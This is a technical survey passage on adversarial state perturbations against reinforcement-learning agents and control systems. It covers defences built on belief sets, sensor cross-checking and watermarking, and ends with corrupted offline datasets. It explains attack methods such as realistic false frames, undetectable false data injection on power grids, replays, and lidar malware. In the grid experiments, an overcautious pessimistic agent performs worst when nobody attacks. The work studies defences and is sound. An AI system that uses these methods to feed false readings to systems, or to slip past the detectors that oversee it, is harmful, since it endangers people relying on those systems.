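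The defences help in Freeway and make no difference in Pong, and in the simulator the defended agents score lower than the undefended one. Some of the gap in the simulator may exist even without an attack, since the comparison gives an unattacked score only for the undefended agent. In Pong, smoothness training had produced agents whose every action was provably immune to changes of 1/255, but an agent of the same type lost every point against SHIFT. Falsifying just a quarter of the frames lowered its score to −20.8. The proof is still correct but does not cover the images SHIFT produces. The comparison did not include ATLA or the regret-based agents.

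By another measure, the false frames are closer to the true ones than those of the older attacks. On a standard index of image similarity, where 1 means identical, SHIFT-O's frames in Freeway scored 0.999, compared with 0.997 for a gradient attack limited to 1/255 and 0.746 for one limited to 15/255. Removing one small car changes a few pixels by a lot and leaves the rest alone, whereas a per-pixel limit allows small changes to every pixel but no large change to any. Huang and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2017. When they limited the total change instead of the change per pixel, the best attack on Pong added a false ball below the real one, and attacks of this type did the most damage.

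In fairness, the defences were never claimed to cover such cases. Zhang and colleagues restricted perturbations to neighbouring states so that the observation would still be meaningful, and Liang and colleagues listed other attacks, such as a printed patch placed in view of the camera, as an open problem. Small perturbations are still a reasonable model of a slightly inaccurate sensor. SHIFT also assumes a very capable attacker, who sees the true state in real time, knows the agent's policy and all its defences, and can replace whole frames before the agent receives them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that neither version is perfectly hidden, because objects vanish abruptly in SHIFT-O and a single true frame would expose SHIFT-I's imaginary episode.

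Enlarging the perturbation set to include such images would not solve the problem. If a realistic picture of an empty crossing counts as a small change from a crossing with a pedestrian on it, a policy that acts the same on both must either brake at every empty crossing or drive on at every pedestrian. The agent in the three rooms had the same problem, since it could protect itself only by disregarding the report. To do better, an agent needs evidence from outside the current image. Two of the other defences that Sun and colleagues tested use earlier frames to reconstruct the true one. When SHIFT-O falsified a quarter of the frames in Pong, agents with these defences scored between −9 and −10, while the three smoothness-based agents scored −20 or worse.

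## Working out the true state from earlier observations

An agent that judges each observation in isolation cannot detect a false one that is plausible. If it also remembers what it has seen and done, it can reject observations that don't fit that history. A robot that was beside the west wall a moment ago and has taken one step cannot be beside the east wall, whatever its position sensor reports. Given a limit on how far an attacker can shift a reading and a model of how its moves change its position, the robot can rule out every position that contradicts its history and choose an action that is safe in all the others.

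### What memory can add

*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) studies state-adversarial decision processes in which the agent may use its whole history. Memory helps even in the ring of three rooms, where the attacker can make the reports worthless by always naming the same room. An agent that knows it starts in room 1 can move to the next room and stay there. This earns the full 100 points under any attack, twice what tossing a coin earns.

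The same plan earns 99 from room 2 but nothing from room 3, because its one move takes the agent into room 1, where it stays. Kaplowitz and colleagues use this example to prove that even with memory there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, a question Zhang and colleagues left open in 2020. A best policy does exist if the probability of each starting state is fixed, and Kaplowitz and colleagues give the first algorithm that approximates it. They split each time step in two, so that the attacker chooses a report in the first half and the agent acts in the second. This turns the problem into a type of game that an existing solver can handle. They ran the algorithm on small games and on the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 steps ahead.

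### Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) develops a more practical method, in which the agent keeps a set of the states it has not ruled out, without assigning them probabilities. To calculate probabilities with Bayes' rule, the agent would have to know how likely each observation is in each state, which depends on the attacker's unknown plan. To maintain the set, it only has to know a limit on what the attacker can do.

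Let M be the set of states still possible before a new reading s̃ arrives, and let B(s̃) be all the states from which the attacker could have produced that reading. At each step the agent does three things:

1. It keeps only the states that could have produced the reading: M′ = M ∩ B(s̃).
2. It applies the worst-case rule, choosing the action whose lowest value over the remaining states is highest: a = argmaxₐ min over m in M′ of Q(m, a).
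3. It moves the remaining states forward through the known dynamics, so that the next M is {s′ : P(s′ | m, a) > 0 for some m in M′}.

Q(m, a) is the value of taking action a when the true state is m. As long as the agent is right about the attacker's limit and the dynamics, the true state stays in the set.

A later study, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026), uses a grid small enough to work through by hand. It has five rows and five columns, numbered from 0, with row 0 at the top. Reaching the gold at (0, 3) earns 10 points, reaching the bomb at (4, 3) loses 10, and either one ends the episode. Every other step loses 1 point. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and stays put if it hits a wall. The attacker may report the agent's true cell or any cell next to it.

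Suppose the agent is at (4, 2), just left of the bomb, and the attacker reports (3, 2). An agent that trusted the report would rate moving up and moving right equally, since both lead towards the gold, but moving right would take it onto the bomb. An agent with a belief set keeps five cells as possible positions: (3, 2), (2, 2), (4, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 3). With exact values for this grid, the worst-case value over these cells is 6 for moving up, 4 for moving left, and −10 for moving right or down, so the agent moves up.

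Each candidate cell moves up with the agent, giving (2, 2), (1, 2), (3, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3). The agent's true position is now (3, 2). Which cells it can rule out next depends on the attacker's second report.

| Second report | Cells still possible |
|---|---|
| (2, 2), one row too high again | All five |
| (3, 2), the truth | (2, 2) and (3, 2) |
| (3, 1), one column too far left | (2, 1) and (3, 2) |
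| (3, 3), one column too far right | (2, 3) and (3, 2) |
| (4, 2), one row too low | (3, 2) only |

An attacker that changes its lie gives the agent information, and in the last row the agent can work out its exact position. The agent learns nothing from a repeated lie or from honest reports, because an agent that really started at (3, 2) and moved up to (2, 2) would receive the same reports as in the first row. In open ground the agent cannot tell a steady error from no error, and its set of possible positions shrinks only when it runs into a wall or passes a cell that would have ended the episode.

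### Why the learning need not settle

The agent learns Q in a clean environment where it can see the true state. Training simulates an attacker who picks the report that leads the agent to the worst available action. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward R and arrives in s′, the update moves Q(s, a) towards R + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the worst-case rule gives after the attacker falsifies the report of s′. Ordinary Q-learning uses the best action in s′ instead.

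The ordinary Q-learning update is a contraction when γ is below 1. A full round of updates shrinks the largest difference between two value tables to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated rounds bring both tables toward the same values. The pessimistic update lacks this property, because the action it scores in s′ depends on the values of other states. Sun and Zheng show this with a three-state example in which the attacker can report any state as any other and every action leads to state 2.

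| Action | First table: states 1, 2, 3 | Second table: states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 12, 11, 3 | 4, 2, −2 |
| a₂ | 12, 10, 2 | 4, 0, −1 |
| a₃ | 12, 8, 1 | 4, 1, −3 |

The largest difference between the tables is 10, for a₂ in state 2. In that state, the worst-case rule picks a₁ with the first table, which is worth 11, and a₂ with the second, which is worth 0. If γ is 0.99, one round of updates leaves the tables 0.99 × 11 = 10.89 apart, up from 10. Ordinary Q-learning would use the best value in state 2 from each table, 11 and 2, and leave the tables at most 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 apart.

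The example shows only that pessimistic learning is not guaranteed to settle; it may still work in practice. Sun and Zheng prove the weaker result that, in the long run, it loses at most (1 + γ) / (1 − γ)² · Δ in value compared with the best policy in an attack-free world. Δ is proportional to the attacker's limit ε and also depends on how sharply rewards and transitions change from one state to the next. At γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying Δ is 19,900, so the bound is far too loose to predict a score.

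### Particles and restored images

An agent can list every possible state on a small grid, but not when states are continuous positions or images. For continuous positions, Sun and Zheng use a neural network that keeps 30 weighted guesses, called particles, and revises them after each action and observation. They tested it in a 10 × 10 maze where each move covers 0.5 units, gold adds 200 points and a bomb subtracts 50. When a learned attacker could shift the reported position by up to 0.5, the agent with particles averaged 177 points, compared with −36 for an ordinary agent, −68 for one with the smoothness penalty and −63 for a WocaR agent. The comparison with WocaR is weak evidence of resistance to attacks, because the WocaR agent also scored −63 when nobody attacked.

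The agent needed both parts of the method. Under a gradient attack of the same size, it scored 176 with particles and the worst-case rule together, 46 with particles alone and −71 with the worst-case rule alone. Each figure is an average over only ten episodes, and the scores varied widely, but the gaps are large.

For images, they restore a clean frame with a diffusion model trained on unattacked frames, so that it learns what real ones look like. When a frame arrives, the agent may add a little random noise, then runs the model's noise-removal process for a few steps to produce four restored versions. It treats these four as the possible states and applies the worst-case rule to them.

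Restoration works because an attack that changes every pixel slightly almost always produces a frame that could never occur in the game. In Pong, a white bar always has a brightness of 236 out of 255, and a change of up to 15 can leave its pixels anywhere between 221 and 251. The model removes such errors without information about the attack's strength. With changes of up to 15/255, a learned attacker reduced the smoothness-penalty agent's Pong score to −20 and WocaR's to −21, while the agent with restored frames scored 19.3. Without an attack, that agent scored slightly lower than the others in Pong (19.9 compared with 21) and lower than an ordinary agent in Freeway (28.8 compared with 34).

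In Pong, restoring the frames provided nearly all of this protection. The agent scored 18.8 with restored frames but no worst-case rule, and −21 with the rule but no restored frames. This version cleans each input separately, so it uses no history. It is also slow, processing 6.6 frames a second compared with 502 for the smoothness-penalty agent, although a compressed diffusion model raised its speed to 93.

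Another defence, DMBP, uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the current state from earlier observations, then passes the result to an ordinary policy. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that a straightforward use of DMBP performs poorly because it relies on knowing the true starting state. The user must also set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each type and strength of noise, which is awkward if an attacker chooses the noise.

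Both defences fail against false images that look real. When Sun and colleagues used SHIFT-O on every frame in the driving simulator, Sun and Zheng's defence scored 18.8 and DMBP scored 20.8, about half of what an ordinary agent scored without an attack. SHIFT-I, which uses an imaginary episode, lowered the scores to 4.8 and 6.2. Both defences could use the last four steps in these tests, but the attacker had made those steps match the false images.

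Against the imaginary episode in Freeway, Sun and Zheng's defence scored 10.6 points and DMBP scored 19.2. An agent can score about 21 in that game by always moving forward, whatever it observes. Sun and Zheng found that WocaR did this under strong pixel attacks, so a Freeway score near 20 is weak evidence that a defence is working.

### Pessimism when learning and when acting

Sun and Zheng's method is pessimistic both in the values it learns and in how it picks actions. Picking actions this way takes extra computation because the agent has to update and search its set of possible true states before every decision. If the learned values were enough on their own, the agent could skip that work and act greedily, taking the action with the highest value for the reported state.

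Venkatesh and colleagues separated the two with a variant called PB-GT, for "pessimistic behavior, greedy target". During training, it uses the worst-case rule to choose actions under attack but updates its values as in ordinary Q-learning. Once trained, it acts greedily. They then tested all four combinations of the two sets of learned values and the two ways of acting.

On the 5 × 5 grid, they trained 500 agents of each kind from different random seeds and stopped any episode that reached 1,000 steps. They also trained 21 attackers, six of which could see the agent's belief set as well as its true position. The "own attackers" column below gives the average return against three attackers trained against the same kind of agent. For agents that act on the belief set, these are attackers that can see it. The last column takes each agent's lowest return, whether against one of the 21 attackers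 or with no attack, and averages it over the 500 agents.

| Learned values | Way of acting | No attack, mean (median) | Own attackers | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7 (7) | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Worst-case | −687 (−788) | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 (7) | −690 | −976 |
| PB-GT | Worst-case | −732 (−828) | −611 | −848 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 (7) | −564 | −950 |

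Measured by lowest return, the worst-case rule beat greedy action for 89.6% of the agents with pessimistic values and 76.4% of the agents with PB-GT values. Pessimistic values added a smaller gain, beating PB-GT values in 65.4% of cases when both agents used the worst-case rule. Being attacked during training helped little by itself, since the greedy PB-GT agent did about as badly under attack as the ordinary agent.

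The fully pessimistic agent did much worse against attackers that could see the belief set, averaging −435, compared with −159 against attackers that could not. In 2024 Sun and Zheng named an attacker that exploits the agent's belief as an open problem, so their tests probably made the method look stronger than it is.

None of these agents is safe in any useful sense. When nobody attacks, an ordinary agent earns about 7 points, while the fully pessimistic one loses 687, which is worse than it does against its own attackers. In a log of 50 of the agents, 69.7% of unattacked episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. After each reading, the set of possible cells held 3.64 cells on average without an attack and 2.53 with one, as one would expect if honest reports rarely narrow the set but lies that change do narrow it.

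Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the loss to overcaution on a small map, where an error of one cell is large and the set often includes a cell next to the bomb. They have not tested this explanation on a larger grid. The worst-case rule alone need not cause such a loss. If the values are exact and the set excludes the gold and bomb cells, where the episode ends, an agent that follows the rule and receives honest reports reaches the gold from every starting cell, wasting at most one step against the top wall. The loss may therefore be partly due to errors in the learned values, or to the inclusion of the gold and bomb cells in the agents' sets, which began with all 25 cells.

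As a remedy, they suggest using the worst-case rule only when the set is large or the best actions are close in value. On this grid, the size of the set would be a poor signal because the set was larger when nobody was attacking.

The results were better on a continuous version of the grid, where each move covers 0.5 units and the attacker can shift each coordinate by 0.25. The agent's belief is a rectangle that it calculates from the known dynamics, so the rectangle always contains the true position. Venkatesh and colleagues ran the four combinations on five seeds. One attacker searched 32 possible reports at each step, and another learned by playing against the agent.

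| Learned values | Way of acting | No attack | Search attacker | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Worst-case | 2.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | 4.4 | −15.4 | −15.1 |
| PB-GT | Worst-case | 4.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 4.6 | −17.0 | −17.6 |

Nearly all of the protection here comes from how the agent chooses actions, and pessimistic values add nothing measurable. The protection also depends heavily on memory. In a further test on ten seeds, an agent that applied the worst-case rule to every position near the latest reading, without using its history, scored −28.2 against the learned attacker. This was worse than the ordinary agent's −18.1, while the agent with memory scored 1.3.

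The third task was CartPole, in which an agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. An ordinary agent averaged 291 steps with random errors of up to 0.05 in each reading, and 300 steps against a search attacker. The same network lasted all 500 steps in both cases when it used the worst-case rule and a calculated belief, without further training. Fine-tuning with pessimistic updates gave slightly lower averages, 484 and 459. Results against a learned attacker were less clear, because it often failed to find any attack that ended an episode.

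Choosing an action with the worst-case rule took 6.8 times as long as choosing greedily on the small grid, 2.3 times as long on the continuous one and 34 times as long on CartPole. A CartPole decision still took only about 1.1 milliseconds, but the agent checked just 16 points in its set, and a more thorough search would take longer.

### What the agent has to know in advance

The agent needs an upper limit on how much the attack can change an observation. If the limit is too low, the set of possible states can exclude the true one, and the agent will protect itself in states it is not in. If the limit is too high, the set grows and the agent has fewer safe actions. Even a correct limit gives little protection once it is large. In CartPole tests on two seeds with constant errors in the pole sensors, the agent lasted the full 500 steps at a limit of 0.05, but only 140 at 0.10 and 9 at 0.15.

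An empty set would be useful evidence, because it means that either the limit or the model of the dynamics is wrong. In their grid experiments, Venkatesh and colleagues have the agent trust the latest reading when the set is empty, which is hard to justify if someone may have falsified that reading. This never happened in the runs they logged, because every attacker stayed within the limit.

The agent also needs to know how its actions change the state. The calculated beliefs in the continuous grid and CartPole use the true equations of motion, which are rarely known exactly for real systems. Learning the belief instead can greatly reduce performance. With learned particles in CartPole, Venkatesh and colleagues' agent averaged 132 steps without an attack and 11 under a learned attacker. An ordinary agent averaged 499 without an attack.

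Even an exact model of the system's dynamics helps only if the agent knows about every action that affects the system. At Natanz, the malware rather than the plant's control program closed the valves, so the recorded pressures were consistent with everything the program had done. Researchers have also designed "illusory" attacks, which keep the whole history of false observations statistically consistent.

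### Planning a lie for a robot with memory

Memory protects an agent from false readings only if the agent uses it to check them. The robot in *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* has a memory but uses it only to navigate. It crosses a grid by reacting to beacons, and where there is no beacon, it chooses its direction based on the last one it passed. The attacker knows these rules and swaps some beacon signals once, before the robot sets out, to send it to a decoy.

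Finding the best set of swaps within a budget is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof shows that an attacker who could always find the best set could also solve the knapsack problem, which asks which items to pack to get the most value within a weight limit. Each item becomes a place the robot might visit, with probability proportional to the item's value. Falsifying the signal there uses an amount of the budget equal to the item's weight and sends the robot to the decoy. With items of weight 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, values of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 respectively, and a weight limit of 7, the best choice is the items of weight 1, 2 and 4. Their total value is 100, and falsifying the matching signals gives the attacker a 25% chance of success.

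To solve actual cases, the study uses mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method for problems that combine yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities. A variable x is 1 if the attacker makes a particular swap and 0 if not, and a variable z is the probability of reaching the decoy from a given situation. The equations contain the product of x and z, which is not linear, so the program replaces it with a new variable l and the constraints l ≥ 0, l ≤ x, l ≤ z and l ≥ z − (1 − x). Under these constraints, l equals z when x is 1, and 0 when x is 0.

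In the main experiment, a robot crosses a 5 × 5 grid with seven beacons and a hazardous cell in the middle. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise. Without tampering, the robot has a 91.5% chance of reaching its goal and an 8.5% chance of entering the hazard. Changing a single beacon's signal raises the chance of entering the hazard to 72.0%, and changing two raises it to 86.1%. Changing more than two raises it to at most about 86.4%.

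The hardness result therefore offers a defender little reassurance. It concerns finding the best possible attack in the worst case, but an attacker needs only a good one, and here one well-chosen swap caused most of the damage. The program also found optimal attacks on grids of up to 45 × 45 cells, with more than 1.6 million variables. The study did not test a robot that checks its readings. A robot that kept a set of possible positions might notice a beacon it could not yet have reached, so the attacker would have to choose swaps that also fit the robot's route.

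## Cross-checking several sensors when some are compromised

If an aircraft's two altimeters read 1,000 m and 1,400 m, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. If a third altimeter also reads 1,000 m, and at most one of the three is false, then the height is 1,000 m. This holds however far the attacker moves the false reading and however well it fits the aircraft's recent movements. But the defence depends on how many sensors the attacker can reach. An attacker who controls two of the three altimeters can set both to 1,400 m, which makes the correct reading look like the false one.

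### How many false sensors a system can correct

Most sensors in a plant or vehicle measure different things, so the controller cannot simply take a vote. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when such a system can still recover its state. They consider linear systems:

x(t+1) = A x(t),  y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

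The vector x is the state, y contains the readings of the p sensors, A describes how the state changes in one time step, and C describes what each sensor measures. The error e(t) is zero for an unattacked sensor and can be any number for an attacked one. The attacker controls at most q sensors, and the set of attacked sensors does not change over time. Known control inputs would add a term to the first equation without changing the result.

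The controller can recover the state despite any attack on up to q sensors if and only if the state could still be determined after removing any 2q sensors. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) states this condition. The number is 2q because the controller has to choose between two explanations of the readings, each of which may assume that a different set of q sensors is compromised.

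Suppose up to q of p sensors can give false readings, and that with some 2q sensors removed, the remaining readings fit both state x₁ and state x₂. The removed sensors can be split into two groups of q, with the first showing what it would show in x₁ and the second what it would show in x₂. Either the state is x₁ and the second group is false, or it is x₂ and the first group is false. Both explanations fit all the readings, so no calculation can determine which is true. Conversely, if two states each explain the readings with at most q false sensors, then at least p − 2q sensors are accurate in both explanations, and their readings fit both states.

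Detecting false readings is easier than correcting them, because the state only has to remain determinable after removing any q sensors, rather than any 2q. Two altimeters are enough to detect one false reading, and three are enough to correct it. Since some sensors must remain after removing 2q, a system can never correct attacks on half of its sensors or more. Fawzi and colleagues proved that for almost all pairs of matrices A and C, any number of false sensors below half is correctable. But "almost all" refers to matrices with no special structure, and real systems often have a lot of structure.

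For example, suppose a cart on a track has two position sensors and a speedometer. If an attacker adds 3 m to every reading from one position sensor, the speedometer's readings are equally consistent with both position sensors. Removing the two position sensors would leave only the speedometer, which cannot locate the cart, so this system cannot correct even one false sensor. Three position sensors could correct one, because successive positions also give the speed.

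Changing how the cart moves can help too. Fawzi and colleagues show that a local controller with secure access to the true state can often be designed to make the system as resilient as possible. Suppose this controller pushes the cart towards the middle of the track with a force that grows with distance from the middle. Changes in speed then depend on position, so speedometer readings over time are enough to work out both. A remote monitor that receives the three sensors' readings over an insecure link could then correct for one false sensor.

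### Computing the estimate

The exact method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that could explain all the readings. It finds the true state whenever the 2q condition holds, but the problem is NP-hard in general. With 20 sensors, there are 15,504 ways to choose which five sensors to treat as false. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) uses a solver that combines a logical search over which sensors are false with numerical constraints on the state.

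Fawzi and colleagues also give a faster method, which adds up how much the sensors disagree with a candidate state instead of counting how many disagree. This makes the problem convex, so standard software can solve it efficiently. For altimeter readings of 1,000, 1,000 and 1,400 m, the total disagreement is smallest at 1,000 m, whereas the average is 1,133 m.

The faster method can fail where the exact one succeeds. It works reliably only if, for every possible difference between two states, any q sensors together respond less strongly than the remaining sensors combined. If the third altimeter reported in decimetres, its disagreements would count ten times as much, and the estimate would match its false reading of 1,400 m. Converting the units would fix this case, but a position sensor and a speedometer have no common unit.

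If the attacker may control too many sensors for the condition to hold, the controller can keep every state that fits the readings of enough sensors. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) and *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), which concerns flight control, both do this and look for actions that are safe in all the remaining states. If two altimeters disagree, the autopilot would descend no further than is safe from 1,000 m. The set of remaining states resembles the belief sets of pessimistic Q-learning, but it comes from a limit on the number of false sensors rather than on the size of the error. Checking every combination of sensors is again the bottleneck for real-time use.

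### False readings that agree with each other

Electricity grids have hundreds of meters whose readings the control centre checks against each other, yet an attacker can pass the check by falsifying a few of them together. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, which expands on a paper from 2009, explain how. In the simplified model that they study, the meter readings are z = Hx + e, where x contains the voltage angles at points in the grid, H depends on the layout and properties of the lines, and e is measurement error. The control centre estimates the state by weighted least squares,

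x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀW z,

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. It then compares the readings with those that the estimate predicts, and raises an alarm if the residual ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold.

Now suppose the attacker adds Hc to the readings, for any vector c. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖,

exactly what it was before. The false readings are those that a real change of c in the state would have produced, so the alarm has nothing to detect.

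For example, consider a grid with three meters, where the first two measure the angles x₁ and x₂ and the third measures a flow proportional to x₁ − x₂. If the true readings are 10, 4 and 6, an attacker who changes only the first to 15 produces a residual of 2.9. If the attacker also changes the third to 11, the residual returns to zero and the control centre concludes that x₁ is 15.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on simulated grids, the largest of which had 1,122 meters. In most cases, falsifying 10 meters was enough to introduce a chosen error into a chosen state variable. An attacker who would accept any error needed to falsify at most four, and a search on an ordinary PC found a suitable set in about 110 milliseconds. By the 2q condition, no method working from a single set of readings can therefore guarantee to correct more than one false meter in the largest grid. The general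 limit of just under half would be 560, but the limit here is much lower because each meter responds only to its own part of the grid.

The attack is difficult to carry out. Liu and colleagues point out that the grid's configuration is normally available only to the control centre and changes often with maintenance and outages, and that many meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd. The linear model is less accurate for large grids, but switching to the full nonlinear equations does not remove the weakness. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) constructs false readings that satisfy those equations too, which residual tests may fail to distinguish from normal data.

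In the linear model, a defender can rule out the attack by securing enough meters that their readings alone determine the state. In the three-meter grid, securing any two is enough, because any change to the third would alter the residual.

### Testing whether the sensors respond

Cross-checking also fails when an attacker replays a recording of all the sensors, because the recorded readings are consistent with each other. The controller can expose a recording by adding a small random signal to its own actions and checking whether the readings respond. Mo and Sinopoli proposed this in 2009, and engineers now call it *watermarking*.

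*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) gives a short account of why it works. If the controller sends the command u(t) plus a secret random signal φ(t), it can compute

r(t+1) = z(t+1) − A z(t) − B [u(t) + φ(t)],

where z is the reported state and B describes how commands affect the true one. With honest sensors, r contains only random disturbances, which have nothing to do with φ(t). A replayed recording contains the response to an old signal instead of the current one, so r includes −Bφ(t) and is correlated with the signal that the controller has just sent.

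A stronger signal exposes the replay sooner. If a plant has B = 1 and disturbances with standard deviation 1, and the ordinary commands are the same now as in the recording, a secret signal with standard deviation 0.5 has a correlation of −0.41 with r during a replay. That correlation is three standard errors from zero after about 55 steps. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation is only −0.10 and reaching the same confidence takes about 900 steps. Satchidanandan and Kumar proved for a class of linear plants that even an arbitrarily small signal prevents a malicious sensor from adding significant distortion undetected, but detection with a weak signal may take longer than a controller can wait.

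The random signal also makes the controller perform worse. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) measures this for a process driven by flow pumps, using a standard control cost that combines deviations from the target with control effort. Adding Gaussian noise to the commands raised the cost from 0.79 to 1.04, or 32%. A signal based on time delays in the feedback raised it by only 10% and made the replay faster to detect.

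The test assumes that the attacker cannot work out the correct response to the signal. Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro found in *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* that the test misses attackers who infer a model of the plant. Stuxnet's 21-second loop could not have responded to a fresh signal. But the malware ran on the valve controllers, so a more elaborate version could have read the commands and simulated the response.

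### Learning how strongly to test

The best strength for the secret signal depends on circumstances, so a learned policy can adjust it as the system runs. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate et al., 2025) trains such a policy with reinforcement learning for the controllers of industrial machine tools. The policy receives the latest measurements and the detector's estimated probability of a replay, and sets the variance of the signal. Its reward penalises strong signals and deviations from normal motion, and favours a confident detector.

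The tests ran on an emulator of a Siemens controller. Halfway through each run, the attacker began replaying old measurements and reversing the commands sent to the machine. The table compares the full reward with two versions that each kept only one term.

| Reward for | Signal size | Deviation from normal motion | Steps to first alarm | Alarms during attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.0050 | 0.00048 | 1.0 | 69% of steps |
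| Weak signal only | 0.0004 | 0.00003 | 34 | 5% of steps |
| Confident detector only | 0.66 | 0.047 | 0 | 99.8% of steps |

Training only for detection sped up detection by only one step and made the machine's motion about a hundred times less accurate. The result for the full reward depends on the maximum signal strength the designer allows. When Aftabi and colleagues cut this limit to a quarter, the average detection delay rose to 16.5 steps.

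A controller that acts on camera images is harder to test, because no one can write equations for how each pixel should respond. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the equations with learned predictions. One network compresses each image to 64 numbers, and another predicts those numbers over the next four time steps from the commands, including the secret signal. The detector combines the differences between predicted and received images over time into a probability of attack. If that probability stays above 0.9, a backup controller brings the robot to a smooth stop using only its joint and motion sensors, which the design assumes the attacker cannot falsify.

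In simulation, a robot arm had to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. The detector caught 29 of 30 replays without raising an earlier false alarm, after a median of 1.23 seconds. Without the secret signal, it caught none. In a separate test under replay, the robot came within 3 cm of the human arm in 20 of 30 episodes without the backup controller and in none with it.

However, the detector also flagged 6 of 30 episodes without an attack. At these rates, if one episode in a hundred were an attack, only about one alarm in 20 would be genuine. Stopping is also not always safe, because the person may keep moving. Parameshwaran and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

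### Learned control with false sensors

A policy can learn to keep working when one of its sensors gives false readings, instead of raising an alarm. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) trains a drone controller to do this in two stages. In the first, a "teacher" network receives the drone's sensor data and the details of each simulated attack, including which sensor is false and by how much. It condenses this information into 20 numbers, and the flight policy learns to act on them. In the second stage, a "student" network learns to produce the same numbers from only the last 200 time steps of sensor data. The drone then flies using just the student and the policy.

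With one sensor falsified at a time, the simulated drone completed 83% to 94% of its missions, depending on the sensor, and never crashed. A policy trained against a learned adversary completed 78% to 92%, also without crashing, so the new design gained little on attacks that both had trained for. The difference was much larger on unfamiliar attacks:

| Falsified in training | Falsified in the test | ARMOR, missions completed | Adversarial training, missions completed |
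|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 60% | 0% |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 50% | 0% |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 70% | 5% |
| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 55% | 5% |

The 2q condition helps explain why the student needs a history. Of the sensors under attack, only GPS measures horizontal position directly, so the others cannot reveal a constant error in the GPS reading. But the attacks are intermittent, and a drone with an accurate position estimate before an attack can use its speed and acceleration to estimate its current position. That estimate gets less accurate with time, and the simulated GPS attacks lasted at most 60 seconds. Unlike the methods for linear systems, the learned controller has no guarantee, even against a single false sensor.

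When a self-driving car's camera and radar disagree, the disagreement alone may not show which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that attacks on the camera had a strong effect, while the radar attacks it tested did much less harm because the system filtered the radar data and weighted it by confidence. The paper proposes estimating how reliable each sensor is and switching to the more reliable one if necessary. If it is still unclear which sensor is wrong, the paper suggests checking each against its own recent readings.

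Counting sensors also overstates a system's protection if one attack can reach several of them. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) studies malware hidden in a car's lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. An attacker can activate the malware remotely to hide objects or add false ones. The study notes that trusting a sensor means trusting its manufacturer, updates and maintenance. If three sensors install the same malicious update, they can all give false readings at once, and a majority vote would then favour the attacker. Because the lidar's false output can look plausible, the study treats comparisons between sensors as a secondary defence, after signed firmware and checks that the sensor is running approved code.

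## Learning from records of which a part is false

A compromised sensor can do harm long after it is repaired, because its false readings stay in the logs. An agent trained on those logs may act wrongly even when all its current sensors are accurate. The danger is greatest in *offline reinforcement learning*, where the agent learns from a fixed set of past records and cannot try out actions. This approach suits tasks such as medical treatment and driving, where experiments could kill people.

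Each record consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The states are whatever the sensors reported, so a false state in a record is a false observation. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), defines the usual threat model (this is a different team from the Zhang and Chen who trained learned attackers). An attacker inspects N clean records and replaces up to εN of them with anything it chooses. The learner receives the result without knowing which records are false. The attacker is limited only by the share ε, much as an attacker in cross-checking is limited by the number of sensors it can reach.

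### The loss that no algorithm can avoid

Suppose 10,000 records cover 100 combinations of state and action, with rewards between 0 and 1. The rarest combination appears in at most 100 records. An attacker who can falsify 0.5% of the data, or 50 records, can alter half of the rarest combination's records and raise its average recorded reward by up to 0.5. Suppose also that another action's true average reward is 0.25 higher than that of the rare one. After the attack, it can appear 0.25 lower. The same records could also occur without any falsification, and the learner can't tell from the records alone which case it is in. If it assumes the wrong one, it loses 0.25 in reward per step.

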